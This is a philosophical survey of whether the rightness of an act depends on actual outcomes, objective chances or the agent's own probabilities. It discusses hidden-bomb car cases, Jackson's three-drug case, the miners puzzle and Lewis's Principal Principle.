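A defender of the chance view could reply that the values should already reflect how much it matters to avoid a disaster, so doubling happiness need not double the value. This reply would deal with the gamble on humanity, but it would make the theory less simple, which was Pruss's complaint. It wouldn't deal with the killing, but many people reject killing one person even when that is certain to save two, and they object to consequentialism rather than to chances. Pruss says that the same problems arise whenever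 people act under uncertainty, even in a deterministic world. They are therefore no reason to prefer the agent's probabilities to the objective ones.

The objection that worried him more in the bomb cases was that an act can be wrong on the chance view even though it had the best result. In the unlucky ignition, the corresponding verdict is that the driver did right although it turned out badly, and he called this a betrayal of what consequence externalists stand for. The best reply is that chances are closely tied to results. Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, holds that anyone who understands the concept must accept that in a long series of similar cases, the frequency of a result will very probably be close to its chance, although no series is long enough to guarantee it. For example, nearly everyone who turns the key of a wired car dies. Someone who cares about how things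 go therefore has every reason to care about chances, and to care about them more than about credences, which can be mistaken to any degree.

This reply works better for policies than for single acts. The driver in the lucky ignition turned the key once and lived. People in her position nearly always die, but that doesn't show that *she* did anything that was bad for her. The defender has to add that living was never one of her options. She could choose to turn the key, but she couldn't choose to have the electrons tunnel, so her choice gave her only a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving. That seems a reasonable account of what an agent does, but it won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Moore that duty depends on what actually happens.

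### If the world is deterministic

So far the chance view has relied on an open future. If the world is deterministic, and the only chances are those given by the basic laws of physics, everything that will happen has a chance of 1 and everything else has a chance of 0. An act's expected value is then the value of the one result it can have, so the chance view gives the same verdicts as the outcome view. Suppose the bomb fails to go off in such a world because of a hairline crack in the igniter. The crack was there before the driver got in, so turning the key was certain to be safe, and on both views she was right to turn it.

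The chance view also faces a technical difficulty. The chance of *O* given *A* is usually defined as the chance of both together divided by the chance of *A*. In a deterministic world, an act that the agent isn't going to perform has a chance of 0, so the chance of any outcome given that act is undefined. Hájek can reply that conditional chances don't depend on this definition. But the driver who stays at home in a deterministic world could have turned the key only if the past or the laws had been slightly different, and it is unclear what chances she would have faced unless we specify the difference. That raises a question very close to the one about counterfactuals that the chance view was meant to avoid.

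In *What Objective Consequentialism Must Be Like*, Vessel says theorists have consistently held that objective consequentialism needs probabilities if and only if the world is indeterministic. He argues that it needs them whether or not the world is deterministic, and not because people are ignorant. His 2007 argument concerns pairs of counterfactuals in which the same supposition leads to incompatible results and neither counterfactual is true. His example in *Counterfactuals for Consequentialists*, in which a demon invites Sam to toss a coin, fits this pattern. Vessel therefore introduces an objective probability that a result *would* follow if the agent acted in a certain way, and uses it where other theories use the agent's credences.

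Vessel's probabilities give the chance view intermediate chances to use in a deterministic world, but only where the result depends on exactly how someone acts, as it does with Sam's coin. For the cracked igniter, the probabilities would still be 1 or 0, or very close, because every ordinary way of turning the key has the same safe result. The same goes for a card already dealt face down, or a drug that a patient's genes have made useless to him.

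A more ambitious response is that not all chances belong to basic physics. Mendel's laws give a 1/4 chance that a certain cross between pea plants will produce a plant with two recessive copies of a gene, and geneticists use that figure to predict and explain what they see, whether or not the motion of every molecule was already determined. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2007 that such figures can't be real chances in a deterministic world, because they don't play chance's role in guiding belief, fixing what is possible and explaining causes. Luke Glynn, Nina Emery, and Christian List and Marcus Pivato have argued that they can be. Shiller sides with Schaffer, at least for his argument about distant effects, which requires the chances to belong to the fundamental laws. A defender of the chance view who uses higher-level chances to reconcile the view with determinism therefore can't rely on Shiller's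 argument as it stands.

Higher-level chances also create a new problem, because the same event can have more than one chance at the same time. Suppose cars of a certain make with a certain fault explode half the time when someone turns the key, but this car will start safely because of the exact position of a few specks of rust. Staying at home is worth 60. Turning the key is worth 50 given how often such faulty cars explode, so the driver should stay at home, but it is worth 100 given the position of the rust, so she should go.

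The chance view can't give both verdicts, because the driver can't do both things. If the specks of rust count, the chance view gives the same verdict as the outcome view. If the higher level counts, the defender needs a reason for choosing it. An obvious reason is that people act on cars and keys, and nobody can decide to bring about one microscopic arrangement rather than another. But the specks were in place before the driver arrived, so she doesn't have to bring them about. She doesn't have to bring about the bomb in the hidden bomb case either, and consequence externalists think the bomb counts even though she doesn't know about it.

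Even at the higher level, there is more than one probability to choose from. Ismael distinguishes general probabilities, which apply to kinds of event, from the probability of a particular event. She thinks there are objective general probabilities even in deterministic physics, such as the probability that a baseball travelling at 40 miles an hour will break a window it hits. But any particular event belongs to indefinitely many kinds. The same throw of two dice can be a throw of fair dice, a throw that follows a double six, and a throw by somebody with crossed fingers. It is hard to say in general which kind to use in assigning a probability to the throw, and on the chance view a person's duty may depend on the answer.

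### A die under a cup and a die in the hand

Even if the world is indeterministic and basic chances are the only ones that count, the chance view treats what is hidden very differently from what hasn't happened yet. Ismael gives the example of a lottery decided by a measurement at noon, which fixes each ticket's chance of winning at 1 or 0. Suppose tickets cost two dollars, the prize is a million dollars, and each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance before noon. Nobody looks at the result right away, so the shop keeps selling tickets until 12:15. On this view, a customer who buys the winning ticket acts wrongly at 11:55, when its expected value is only one dollar, but rightly at 12:05, when it is certain to win. He has the same information and ends up equally rich in both cases.

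The oddity is sharper when an agent must choose between the two kinds of uncertainty. A host offers a guest a free bet that pays twelve dollars if a die lands six. She may bet either on a die that has already landed under a cup or on one that he is about to throw. Her expected winnings are the same either way, since she gives each die a one-in-six chance of being a six. On the chance view, the bet on the unthrown die is worth two dollars, while the bet on the covered die is worth twelve dollars if it landed six and nothing otherwise. The two bets are never equally good, so one choice is always wrong. Five times out of six the covered die isn't a six, and betting on the other die is right. A guest who only wanted to do the right thing as often as possible would therefore always bet on the unthrown die, although this wouldn't increase her expected winnings.

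The timing of the throw matters only on the chance view. On the subjective-probability view the bets are equal, and on the outcome view each choice is equally likely to be right, assuming there are facts about how an unthrown die would land.

A defender can say, as usual, that a criterion of rightness needn't be a method for making decisions, and that the guest should consider how much better one bet is than the other, not just which is better. These replies keep the view from implying bad advice for her, but they don't explain why a fact she can't see should count in full when a future event counts only by its odds.

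The most promising explanation appeals to advice. Someone could have looked under the cup and told her what was there, just as the passer-by in the car park could have told the driver about the bomb, but nobody could have told her how the next throw would come out without what Ismael calls "magical information from the future". On this account, the right act is the one a perfectly informed adviser would recommend at the time, and even that adviser could give only the chances of events that are still open.

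This gives some reason to draw a line between past and future, and it fits the way people talk about the hidden bomb. But it supports the chance view only where someone could have given the advice. Suppose the flaw in the igniter is too small for any instrument to detect. The flaw still changes the chances and therefore, on the chance view, what the driver ought to do, although nobody could have warned or reassured her about it. If we let the adviser know things that nobody could find out, it is no longer obvious why we shouldn't let him know the future too. Limiting him to what somebody could find out raises the questions of who, with what equipment and in how much time. Broad asked Russell much the same thing about "available data", and the answers are about evidence rather than chance.

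### Nine o'clock or five past

Because chances change, a verdict based on them must specify the time at which they are assessed. Suppose the driver decides at nine o'clock to set off at five past. At two minutes past nine, a decaying atom has a 50% chance of arming a bomb in her car. Given the chances at nine, setting off is worth 50 and staying at home is worth 60. By five past, the atom has either armed the bomb or not, so setting off is worth either almost nothing or almost 100.

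A fairly natural answer is that the relevant chances are those at the last moment when she could have done otherwise. Earlier chances leave out things that had already changed when she acted, and later ones would only reflect the result of her act. If she can still change her mind at five past nine, she chooses then, and the earlier chances no longer matter. Her decision at nine was a separate act, which may have been a bad plan even if carrying it out turned out to be right. If instead she handed control to an automatic starter at nine and couldn't stop it, the chances at nine count. The different times therefore create no contradiction, but what she ought to do can change while she sits in the car, learning nothing, because of something that happened under the bonnet.

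One could avoid dates by using Ismael's general probabilities, since the probability that a fair die lands six is the same before and after any particular throw. The two dice would then be treated alike, and so would the lottery tickets. But the general probability that a car explodes when someone turns the key is tiny. The bomb would matter only if the relevant kind were "cars wired to bombs" rather than "cars". The externalist would need a reason to choose that kind that wasn't also a reason to choose "dice showing a six under a cup".

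### A halfway house?

Pruss thinks that an externalist who admits that the act with the better result can be wrong should judge acts by the agent's subjective probabilities. But in his argument, she gives up actual results because there may be no fact about what untaken acts would have led to. If the world is indeterministic, there are facts about those acts' chances of leading to various results, so that reason doesn't apply to chances. His conclusion would follow if she had instead given up actual results because the driver couldn't know them, since the driver doesn't know the chances either.

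It is not arbitrary to stop at the chance view. On this view, the verdict depends on everything about the world that exists when the agent chooses, whether or not anyone knows it, and not on made-up facts about what is still open.

The objective-chance view is precarious because it depends on physics. If determinism is true and only basic chances count, its defender is left with the outcome view. To avoid that, she has to decide which features of the car to include in its description. She could leave out whatever no driver could be expected to discover, but a well-hidden bomb is as hard to discover as a speck of rust. If she leaves out both, her view is close to the evidence version of the subjective-probability view.

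## Should the verdict follow the agent's own probabilities?

A well-hidden bomb and an invisible flaw in the igniter both affect a driver's chances, but she can't consider either when deciding whether to turn the key. On the subjective-probability view, neither affects whether she should turn it. The best-known argument for this view concerns a doctor.

### Jill's three drugs

Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a physician, Jill, whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

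Almost everyone who discusses the case agrees that Jill should give drug A. Suppose that partial relief is certain with drug A and is worth 90, while a complete cure is worth 100 and John's death is worth -500. Jill thinks drug B equally likely to cure and to kill, so by her credences its expected value is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (-500) = -200,

and the same goes for drug C. The exact figures hardly matter. With even odds, drug A is the best bet as long as John's death is worth less than 80.

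The case is harder for the outcome view than the hidden bomb is. The driver doesn't know about the bomb, so Moore could say that she did wrong unknowingly and wasn't to blame. But Jill knows that one of B and C would do John more good than A, so on the outcome view she knows that giving A is wrong. Yet she plainly should give it. If she cared only about having some chance of acting rightly by that standard, she would pick B or C at random and risk killing John to clear up his skin.

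Donald Regan discussed a case with this structure in 1980, as did Derek Parfit in 1988. In the version in Lasonen-Aarnio's *Perspectives and Good Dispositions*, floodwater is rising and ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, but you can't tell which. You have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten live, and if you block the other, all ten drown. If you block neither, one miner drowns wherever they are. Blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, while leaving both open is certain to save nine. The same structure arises in prudential choices. If John had Jill's information and had to choose his own medicine, he would be a fool to take B or C.

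On Jackson's theory, an agent ought to maximize expected moral utility. The values come from consequentialism's ranking of outcomes, which Jackson thinks people's desires ought to match. The probabilities are the agent's own, and he writes that "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time" (quoted in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). Heydari Fard takes him to hold that an act is also right whenever it has the best outcome, whatever the motive. But then Jill would act rightly if she happened to pick the drug that cures, which Jackson denies. In the footnote Heydari Fard cites, Jackson's point is that people can have bad reasons for performing acts with the highest *expected* moral utility. Jill would still do the right thing if she gave drug A only because she feared a lawsuit.

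### A 99% chance of a cure

Philosophers mostly use this case to argue against the outcome view, but it also counts against the chance view. Whether a drug cures John or kills him may depend entirely on existing facts about his body. If so, the right drug has a chance of 1 of curing him, and the chance view implies that Jill ought to give it, although she can't tell which drug it is.

The problem remains if the drugs work by a process that really is chancy. Suppose that one of the risky drugs has a 0.99 chance of curing John and a 0.01 chance of killing him, and that the other has the reverse. Jill knows this much but can't tell them apart. By the objective chances, the expected values are

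better drug: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (-500) = 94,

worse drug: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (-500) = -494.

On the chance view, Jill ought to give the better of the risky drugs, since 94 is more than 90. But she thinks that drug B is as likely to be the worse one as the better one, so by her credences it is worth

0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × (-494) = -200,

exactly as before. Again she knows that drug A isn't the right choice by the standard in question, and again she should give it.

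Oddie and Menzies, who defend the chance view, rejected the outcome view because it implies that a doctor who prescribes a drug that will probably kill the patient acts rightly if things happen to turn out well. They said that such a doctor acts wrongly by exposing the patient to an unnecessary risk, as Feldman reports in *Actual Utility, The Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. A similar complaint applies to their own view. If Jill picks a risky drug at random and it happens to be the better one, she acts rightly on the chance view, even though, for all she knew, the drug was as likely to kill John as not.

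Since people seldom know the chances, Oddie and Menzies propose a "selection rule" by which an agent weights each hypothesis about the chances by her credence in it, then chooses the act with the best resulting average. The figure of -200 was calculated this way, so by this rule Jill should select drug A. They keep the chance view as the ideal and offer the rule as a way of making decisions.

This distinction fits Jill's case less well than it fits golfers and investors. An investor who buys an index fund hopes for a high return, but Jill can't hope to meet the ideal by giving drug A, which is certain to fall short. Oddie and Menzies reply, in a passage quoted in Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013), that "a miss is not always as bad as a mile". Drug A misses the ideal by only 4, while the worse of the risky drugs misses it by 588. That explains why Jill should give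 drug A, but the explanation relies on her credences about how far each drug might miss.

### Speeding through a junction at night

Jill's credences match her evidence, so her case doesn't show whether the verdict should depend on the probabilities an agent has or on those her evidence supports. Mason defends a form of the evidence-based view, which she calls prospectivism. She takes the name from Michael Zimmerman, who defended a view of this kind in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006).

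Mason imagines driving towards a junction she knows well in the middle of the night. Other cars are rare, and she would probably see one coming, but at her speed a crash would probably kill someone. If she gets home sooner, she can send an email before the London stock exchange opens and perhaps save a lot of people a lot of money. No car is coming, though she doesn't know that, so on the outcome view she may speed through.

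The two versions of the subjective-probability view give different verdicts if the driver is overconfident. Suppose that stopping is worth 0, getting through safely is worth 10, and a crash is worth -100,000. If her evidence supports a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash, speeding has an expected value of about -90, so it is wrong on the evidence version. But she feels sure that nobody else is ever on the road at that hour, and she puts the risk at one in a million. By her own credences, speeding has an expected value of about 9.9, so it is right on the credence version.

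Mason points out that an agent's beliefs about her situation, the probabilities she assigns, and her values could each be either the ones she actually has or the ones she ought to have. In each case, Mason thinks we should ask what a reasonable agent would think in the circumstances. She rejects the agent's actual beliefs as the standard because they might be crazy. She also rejects perfect rationality, because it is too demanding and because perfectly rational agents would never get into many of the situations that real people get into, so it may make no sense to ask what they would believe there. A reasonable agent only has to be good enough at estimating probabilities and at seeing what matters.

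Mason accepts that this standard is vague. On the figures above, speeding becomes the better bet once the risk falls below about one in ten thousand. If one reasonable driver would estimate the risk at one in five thousand and another at one in twenty thousand, Mason's standard doesn't settle what to do. This is a milder form of the problem Broad found in Russell's "available data", and it arises only when a decision is fairly close.

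### Absurd beliefs

The credence version avoids this vagueness, but its verdicts depend on whatever the agent happens to believe. Lasonen-Aarnio considers someone who is irrationally almost certain that all the miners are in the first shaft. Once his credence rises above 0.9, he expects blocking that shaft to save more than nine miners on average. On the credence version, he ought to block it, and so risk ten lives on an irrational belief. A review of Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of an academic reviewer with an unjustified bias against an author. If he believes he ought to write an inaccurate and inflammatory review, on one subjective view he is obliged to write it.

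Mason lists Zimmerman's further objections. If obligations depended on what people believe to be best, anyone without such beliefs would have no obligations. Everyone else could discover their duty by reflection, as Ross noted. Severely misguided people, even Hitler, would be acting rightly.

The reviewer and Hitler cases are better objections to a view that also takes the agent's moral beliefs as given. On Jackson's theory, only the probabilities come from the agent, so a fanatic can't justify a massacre by placing no value on his victims' lives. But if he is convinced, falsely and without evidence, that a peaceful minority is about to poison the water supply, the credence version may still imply that he is right to attack first.

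Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, defends the more extreme view that people are obliged to do what they believe is morally best. He admits that Hitler's order for genocide was permissible if Hitler believed it was morally best, but he doesn't think this is a good reason to reject the view. We can still say that the order was very far from what was in fact morally best, since that needn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

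This reply leaves too little to say against Hitler, since people also fail to do what is best when they give slightly less to charity than they could. Spelman cannot add that Hitler deserved blame, because Spelman holds that people are blameworthy for an act only if they believed they had a morally better alternative.

A defender of the credence version could instead criticise how the fanatic formed his beliefs, perhaps by saying he should have checked the rumour about the water supply before acting on it. But on the credence version, whether he should have checked depends on how likely he thought checking was to change his mind. If he never doubted the rumour, checking would have seemed a waste of time. So the credence version can condemn people who ignore their own doubts but not people who have none, and the evidence version is better in this respect.

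### A story from the inside

Jackson starts from the agent's beliefs because he thinks morality has to guide action. The fact that an act would have the best results is not a guide by itself, he argues, because a guide must in some sense be "present to the agent's mind". He says ethics needs "a story from the inside of an agent".

If expected value is too hard to work out, as Feldman thinks, it provides no such story. He thinks a real Jill would have well over a million options, since he found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on a website. In one outcome he invents, the patient takes a painkiller, feels well enough to be affectionate to his wife, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Asking for Jill's actual credence in this outcome doesn't help, because she has never considered it and has no particular credence in it.

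Elizabeth Harman, commenting on Feldman's paper, suggested that people can know which option has the highest expected value without calculating it. Feldman replied that only a mathematical savant could do that. This is surely too strong, because Jill can see that drug A is a better bet than B or C without deciding whether death is worth -500 or -5,000, and without considering what her patient's children might do. Jackson doesn't require calculation either. He says that people who act spontaneously still act on their beliefs, even though they don't consciously review them.

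Feldman's other point is that a believer in the outcome view can use rough methods too. That is fair for many decisions, where the act most likely to turn out best is also the best bet. But a rough estimate of which drug will have the best result can only lead Jill to B or C. A believer in the outcome view can recommend drug A, but not as an estimate of which act is right on that view. Jill's case is therefore a better argument for expected value than the general complaint that actual results are hard to predict.

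### Harry's colleague

Zimmerman argues that a conscientious person would never deliberately do what she believes to be wrong. But a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug A, knowing that it isn't the best. He concludes that giving drug A isn't wrong, and so the outcome view is false.

Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, objects to this argument. Suppose Jill has studied some philosophy and thinks it 99.98% likely that the outcome view is true. She should still give drug A, although she thinks that doing so is almost certainly wrong. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may risk doing wrong. Smith can't see why a difference of only 0.02 percentage points should then rule out doing something she is sure is wrong.

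Smith also describes a case in which the evidence version seems to have the same problem as the outcome view. Harry is treating Renee, who has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing, or he can prescribe treatment F or treatment G. Renee might recover whichever he chooses, but each option also carries a risk:

| Option | Worst that could happen | Value of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Tremor continues, loses use of right foot | -30 |
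| Treatment F | Tremor continues, loses use of left hand | -110 |
| Treatment G | Tremor continues, loses use of right hand | -160 |

*Harry's options, with the values that Smith assigns.*

Harry can't estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing would not maximize expected value, but doesn't tell him which treatment would. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing, to avoid risking Renee's hands. Harry would then be doing what he knows is wrong on the evidence version, just as Jill does what she knows is wrong on the outcome view. If Zimmerman's argument were sound, it would show that the true standard is minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Smith calls that a wild conclusion, and says somebody could repeat the argument against minimax in a case where the agent knew even less.

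Much depends on what the colleague means. Smith supposes that the colleague's figures make doing nothing worth -24 and treatment F worth 7. But on the evidence version, what Harry ought to do depends on his own evidence, which doesn't include those figures. One of the treatments can be better than doing nothing on the colleague's evidence without being better on Harry's. Jill is in a similar position. She knows that a better-informed doctor would choose drug B or C, but drug A is still the best bet for her. Mason defends the credence version in much the same way.

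She also shows how to repair the case. Suppose Jill has three treatments to choose from. One will probably leave the patient without a foot. Of the other two, one will cure him and the other will kill him. This time, a reasonable person could work out from Jill's evidence which is which, but Jill knows that she can't. A junior doctor might be in this position at the end of a long night, too tired to work out the answer from the patient's chart. On the evidence version, she ought to give the treatment that the chart supports. But she clearly shouldn't try, because she would have to guess which one that is.

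This example makes Spelman's view more attractive. He argues that the wrongness of taking unreasonable risks, which is a main reason for judging people by their evidence instead of by the facts, is also a reason for judging them by their beliefs. The exhausted doctor's credences are evenly divided, whatever the chart supports, so on the credence version she should play safe. The credence version deals better than the evidence version with people who know their limits, but worse with people who don't.

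Zimmerman conceded in 2006 that there may be no very helpful answer for someone who doesn't know what she ought to do. According to the review of his *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he later revised his theory significantly in response to Smith. Mason instead gives up the argument from guidance. She thinks the evidence version doesn't guide everyone, and that people also need a more subjective "ought" for cases like the exhausted doctor's.

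Her own argument for the evidence version is that consequentialists care how much good an act does, not whether it does the most good possible. She compares a tennis player with an investment company. The player can choose a strategy that would win plenty of points but not the match, or gamble on one of two others, one of which would bring victory and the other a heavy defeat. Only winning counts, so she should gamble. The company wants as much money as it can get, but it would be mad to program its software to pursue only the largest possible gain. Morality is like investment in this respect, because a patient with slightly itchy skin is far better off than a dead one, even though neither has the best possible outcome.

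This is a good reason to think that risk affects what is right, but it doesn't show that the relevant risks are the ones based on the agent's evidence. A defender of the chance view also weighs good results against bad ones, and could point out that the company would want its software to use the true chances. Mason takes the data people have entered into the software as given. To rule out the chance view, she has to rely on her further claim that rightness is an instruction to an agent and should suit the agent's position as far as the instruction's aim allows.

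### Can any standard always guide us?

Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity Without Cartesian Privilege*, argues that the credence version doesn't avoid these problems, even though people's credences are in their own minds. She thinks no standard can guide people in every situation because, for anything that might be true of us, we can't always tell whether it is.

One of her arguments comes from Timothy Williamson. Suppose a woman only just feels cold and believes that she does. If she had been very slightly warmer, she would not have felt cold but might still have believed that she did. Her actual belief is true, but it is too close to being mistaken to count as knowledge. The same can happen with credences. In the miners case, a rescuer whose credence that the miners are in the first shaft is almost exactly 0.9 may be unable to tell whether it is above or below 0.9, and so may not know what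 he ought to do on the credence version.

In cases like that, little expected value is at stake, because the options are nearly tied. But Srinivasan also cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues from experiments that people are often wrong about their own imagery and emotions, and know the outside world better than their own minds. If he is right, the difficulty extends beyond borderline cases.

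Anyone who rejects the outcome view because it can't always guide people therefore faces a dilemma. If a standard has to guide people in every situation, no standard qualifies, but if it only has to guide them sometimes, the outcome view may qualify. Srinivasan gives the example of a Passover rule to set one more place than there will be guests. People can follow this rule even though a guest may not turn up.

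A defender of the subjective-probability view can reply that guidance comes in degrees and that her view offers more of it. Srinivasan accepts that this reply is possible but thinks its truth is largely an empirical question. In Jill's case, at least, the view does offer more guidance. She needs no special insight into her own mind to realise that she has no idea which drug is which, but she has no way to find out which one cures. Her case supports a claim about degrees, which is all Jackson's argument needs if he gives up the idea that a moral theory must guide everyone all the time.

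Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the search for a standard people can always apply is a mistake. On her account, the problem with blocking a shaft in the miners case is that you could save all ten only by luck, not that you don't know where the miners are. Anyone disposed to choose one shaft in such circumstances would cause a disaster in many similar cases, and no better way of choosing a shaft is feasible. She proposes assessing choices by whether they come from the best dispositions people could feasibly have.

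Her proposal gives a sensible verdict on the man with the irrational hunch, who shows a bad disposition even if he saves everyone. It also fits most of the car cases, since starting a car that shows no sign of a bomb is a good habit for an injured driver who needs a hospital. But Lasonen-Aarnio needs to specify which cases count as "similar". If they all involve a hidden bomb, turning the key is a disastrous habit. She therefore has to explain why the cases should vary in ways the driver can't detect, which is hard to do without mentioning the driver's evidence.

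### Knowingly doing wrong

Some philosophers still hold that Jill ought to give the drug that would in fact cure John. According to Mason, Feldman took this position in 1986. Graham defends the same side, with qualifications, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*.

Graham's opening example is a moral counterpart of the hidden bomb. Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen could help by switching on the light. Somebody has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people, but Chen has no reason to suspect this. Graham says that a defender of objective standards will call flipping the switch wrong but blameless, like taking somebody else's coat because it looks identical to your own. Chen would even deserve blame for *not* flipping it, since as far as she knows, helping has no downside. In response to the complaint that objective standards don't guide action, Graham asks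 in what way a theory has to be usable, and by whom.

The appeal to blameless wrongdoing is enough to handle Chen's case, because he doesn't know about the bomb, but not Jill's, because she knows that drug A isn't the best. As Mason explains it, Graham's answer to cases like Jill's is that people sometimes ought to do what they know is wrong to avoid the risk of doing something much worse. Giving drug A is a minor wrong, while giving B or C might be no wrong at all or a terrible one.

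Suppose we measure how wrong an act is by how far its result falls short of the best available. On the original figures, drug A is wrong by 10. Drug B is wrong by 0 or 600, with even odds, so its expected wrongness is 300. The act with the least expected wrongness is always the act with the highest expected value, if both are calculated from the same probabilities. This is because an act's expected wrongness is the expected value of the best available result minus the act's own expected value, and the first of these is the same for every option.

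Mason suspected something like this. She argues that if degrees of wrongness have definite sizes, Graham's proposal is her own in clumsier words. If they are only a ranking, she says, nobody can tell whether avoiding a small wrong is worth the risk of a great one. She prefers to say that drug A is right and that the other drug would have been best. Graham can answer that his wording keeps a link between wrongness and what actually happens to people. But he has to accept that someone deciding what to do shouldn't always avoid what she knows to be wrong.

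The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) gives a reason to doubt Graham's assumption that conscientious people are ultimately concerned with avoiding wrongdoing. If they were, they would have some reason to welcome becoming incompetent, since morality requires little of people who can do little. A commenter objected that making yourself incompetent would itself be wrong. The reply gives an example in which the loss of ability is accidental. Suppose you will soon be able to help somebody a lot, a little or not at all, and you will probably choose, wrongly, to help only a little. You then learn that an accident may leave you unable to help. The accident would keep you from acting wrongly, but a conscientious person would see nothing good in it.

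## How are objective chances and the agent's probabilities connected?

The chance view and the subjective-probability view use the same formula with different probabilities. But a reasonable agent's probabilities depend on what she believes about the chances. Someone who thinks her car has a high chance of exploding won't be confident that it will get her where she's going. Lewis stated this connection as an exact principle, so we can use it to work out how the two views are related.

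### The Principal Principle

Lewis begins with a short questionnaire about how strongly you should believe that a coin due to be tossed at noon will land heads. If you are sure that its chance of heads is 50%, the answer is obviously 50%. Lewis thinks the answer is still 50% if you also know that the coin is lopsided and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but somehow remain sure that its chance of heads this time is 50%. This is because the record matters only as evidence about the chance, and you haven't changed your mind about that. But if a fairly reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, you should be almost certain that it did, even if you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%.

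He generalizes these answers in what he calls the Principal Principle. Let C be the credences a reasonable person would have before getting any evidence, let *X* be the proposition that the chance of *A* at time *t* is *x*, and let *E* be any "admissible" evidence that is compatible with *X*. Then

C(*A* given *X* and *E*) = *x*.

Evidence is admissible if it bears on a result only by bearing on the chance of that result. Lewis had no strict definition, but he thought that facts about history up to *t*, however hard to discover, normally qualify, and so do facts about how chances depend on history.

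The principle concerns what an agent thinks the chances are. Lewis points out that it would be absurd to require everyone who faces a fair coin to have a credence of 50% in heads, including people who think the coin is biased. So the driver in the hidden bomb case isn't unreasonable when she feels almost sure of reaching hospital. Her chance of dying is close to 1, but her credence that the chance is that high is only one in a million.

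Lewis also restates the principle as the claim that the chance of an event at a given time is the credence any reasonable person would have in it if she knew the whole history of the world up to then and exactly how chances depend on history. The chance view therefore gives the verdicts that the subjective-probability view would give for someone who knew everything except how chancy events will turn out. Defenders of the chance view who appeal to a perfectly informed adviser have such a person in mind.

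### Averaging over the chances

In Lewis's last question, you aren't sure what the chance of heads is. Your credence is 27% that it is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be the weighted average:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

The same reasoning works for the outcomes of an act. Let each *K* be a hypothesis about all the relevant chances, and let chₖ be the chances if *K* is true. Suppose that the agent has only admissible evidence and that choosing act *A* would tell her nothing about which hypothesis is true. Her credence in an outcome *O* given *A* is then

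C(*O* given *A*) = Σₖ C(*K*) × chₖ(*O* given *A*),

where Σₖ means adding up the results for all the hypotheses. To get the act's expected value, multiply by the value of each outcome and add up over the outcomes. Grouping the terms by hypothesis gives

EV(*A*) = Σₖ C(*K*) × [Σₒ chₖ(*O* given *A*) × V(*O*)].

The part in square brackets is the act's expected value by the chances if *K* is true. So an act's expected value by the agent's credences is an average of the expected values it might have by the chances, weighted by her credence in each hypothesis.

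For the driver who doesn't know of any bomb, there are two hypotheses. If the ignition is wired, turning the key is worth 0.0000000001, and if the car is sound, it is worth 99.9999999999. Her credences in these hypotheses are 0.000001 and 0.999999, so turning the key is worth

0.000001 × 0.0000000001 + 0.999999 × 99.9999999999 ≈ 99.9999.

If she knows about the bomb, she gives all her credence to the first hypothesis, and the average is the expected value calculated from the chances. So the chance view and the subjective-probability view agree in the known bomb case, and whenever the agent knows the chances. They also agree if one act is better than the others on every hypothesis she takes seriously, because its average is then also the highest.

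In other cases, expected value by the agent's credences is only an estimate of expected value by the chances. Suppose the driver has a red car and a blue car, and knows that one is sound and the other is wired to a bomb, but can't tell which is which. If she thinks either equally likely to be the sound one, taking the red car is worth

0.5 × 99.9999999999 + 0.5 × 0.0000000001 = 50,

and so is taking the blue car. Staying at home is worth 60, so on the subjective-probability view she should stay, although, like Jill with her three drugs, she knows that another act is better by the chances.

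Her estimates are sound, even though no car can turn out to be worth exactly what she estimates. The red car isn't worth 50 on either hypothesis, just as no family has the average 2.4 children.

We can use the same figures to work out what information is worth to her. If a passer-by could tell her which car was sound, she would take that car and could expect almost 100 instead of 60, so it would be worth giving up anything less than about 40 to find out. Someone who accepts the subjective-probability view therefore has a good reason to look under the dashboard, even though her duty at each moment depends on her own probabilities.

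### Evidence that bypasses chance

The averaging formula assumes that the agent has no inadmissible evidence. That assumption would fail if the driver knew about the bomb and a forecaster told her that, if she turned the key, the electrons would tunnel around the igniter and she would be safe.

The forecaster has to be extraordinarily accurate for this to matter. Real escapes are so rare that if she gave the wrong answer once in every hundred cases, she would wrongly predict about ten billion escapes for every one she correctly predicted. So suppose instead that 99% of her predictions of an escape have come true, and that she doesn't make them by inspecting igniters. An inspection would provide ordinary, admissible evidence that the chance of an explosion was lower than the driver had thought. Lewis's examples of people with inadmissible evidence are seers who foresee the outcomes of chance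 events and time travellers who have already seen them.

The driver should now be 99% confident that turning the key is safe, so by her credences turning it has an expected value of 99, compared with 60 for staying. By the chances, its expected value is still 0.0000000001. She should therefore turn the key according to the subjective-probability view, and also according to the outcome view if the forecast is true, but turning it is wrong according to the chance view.

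The averaging formula also gives the wrong expected value in this case. The driver is certain about the chances, so averaging over them yields 0.0000000001 again. Oddie and Menzies's selection rule requires agents to average in this way, so it would have her stay at home with her wound even though she is almost certain that she could drive safely to hospital.

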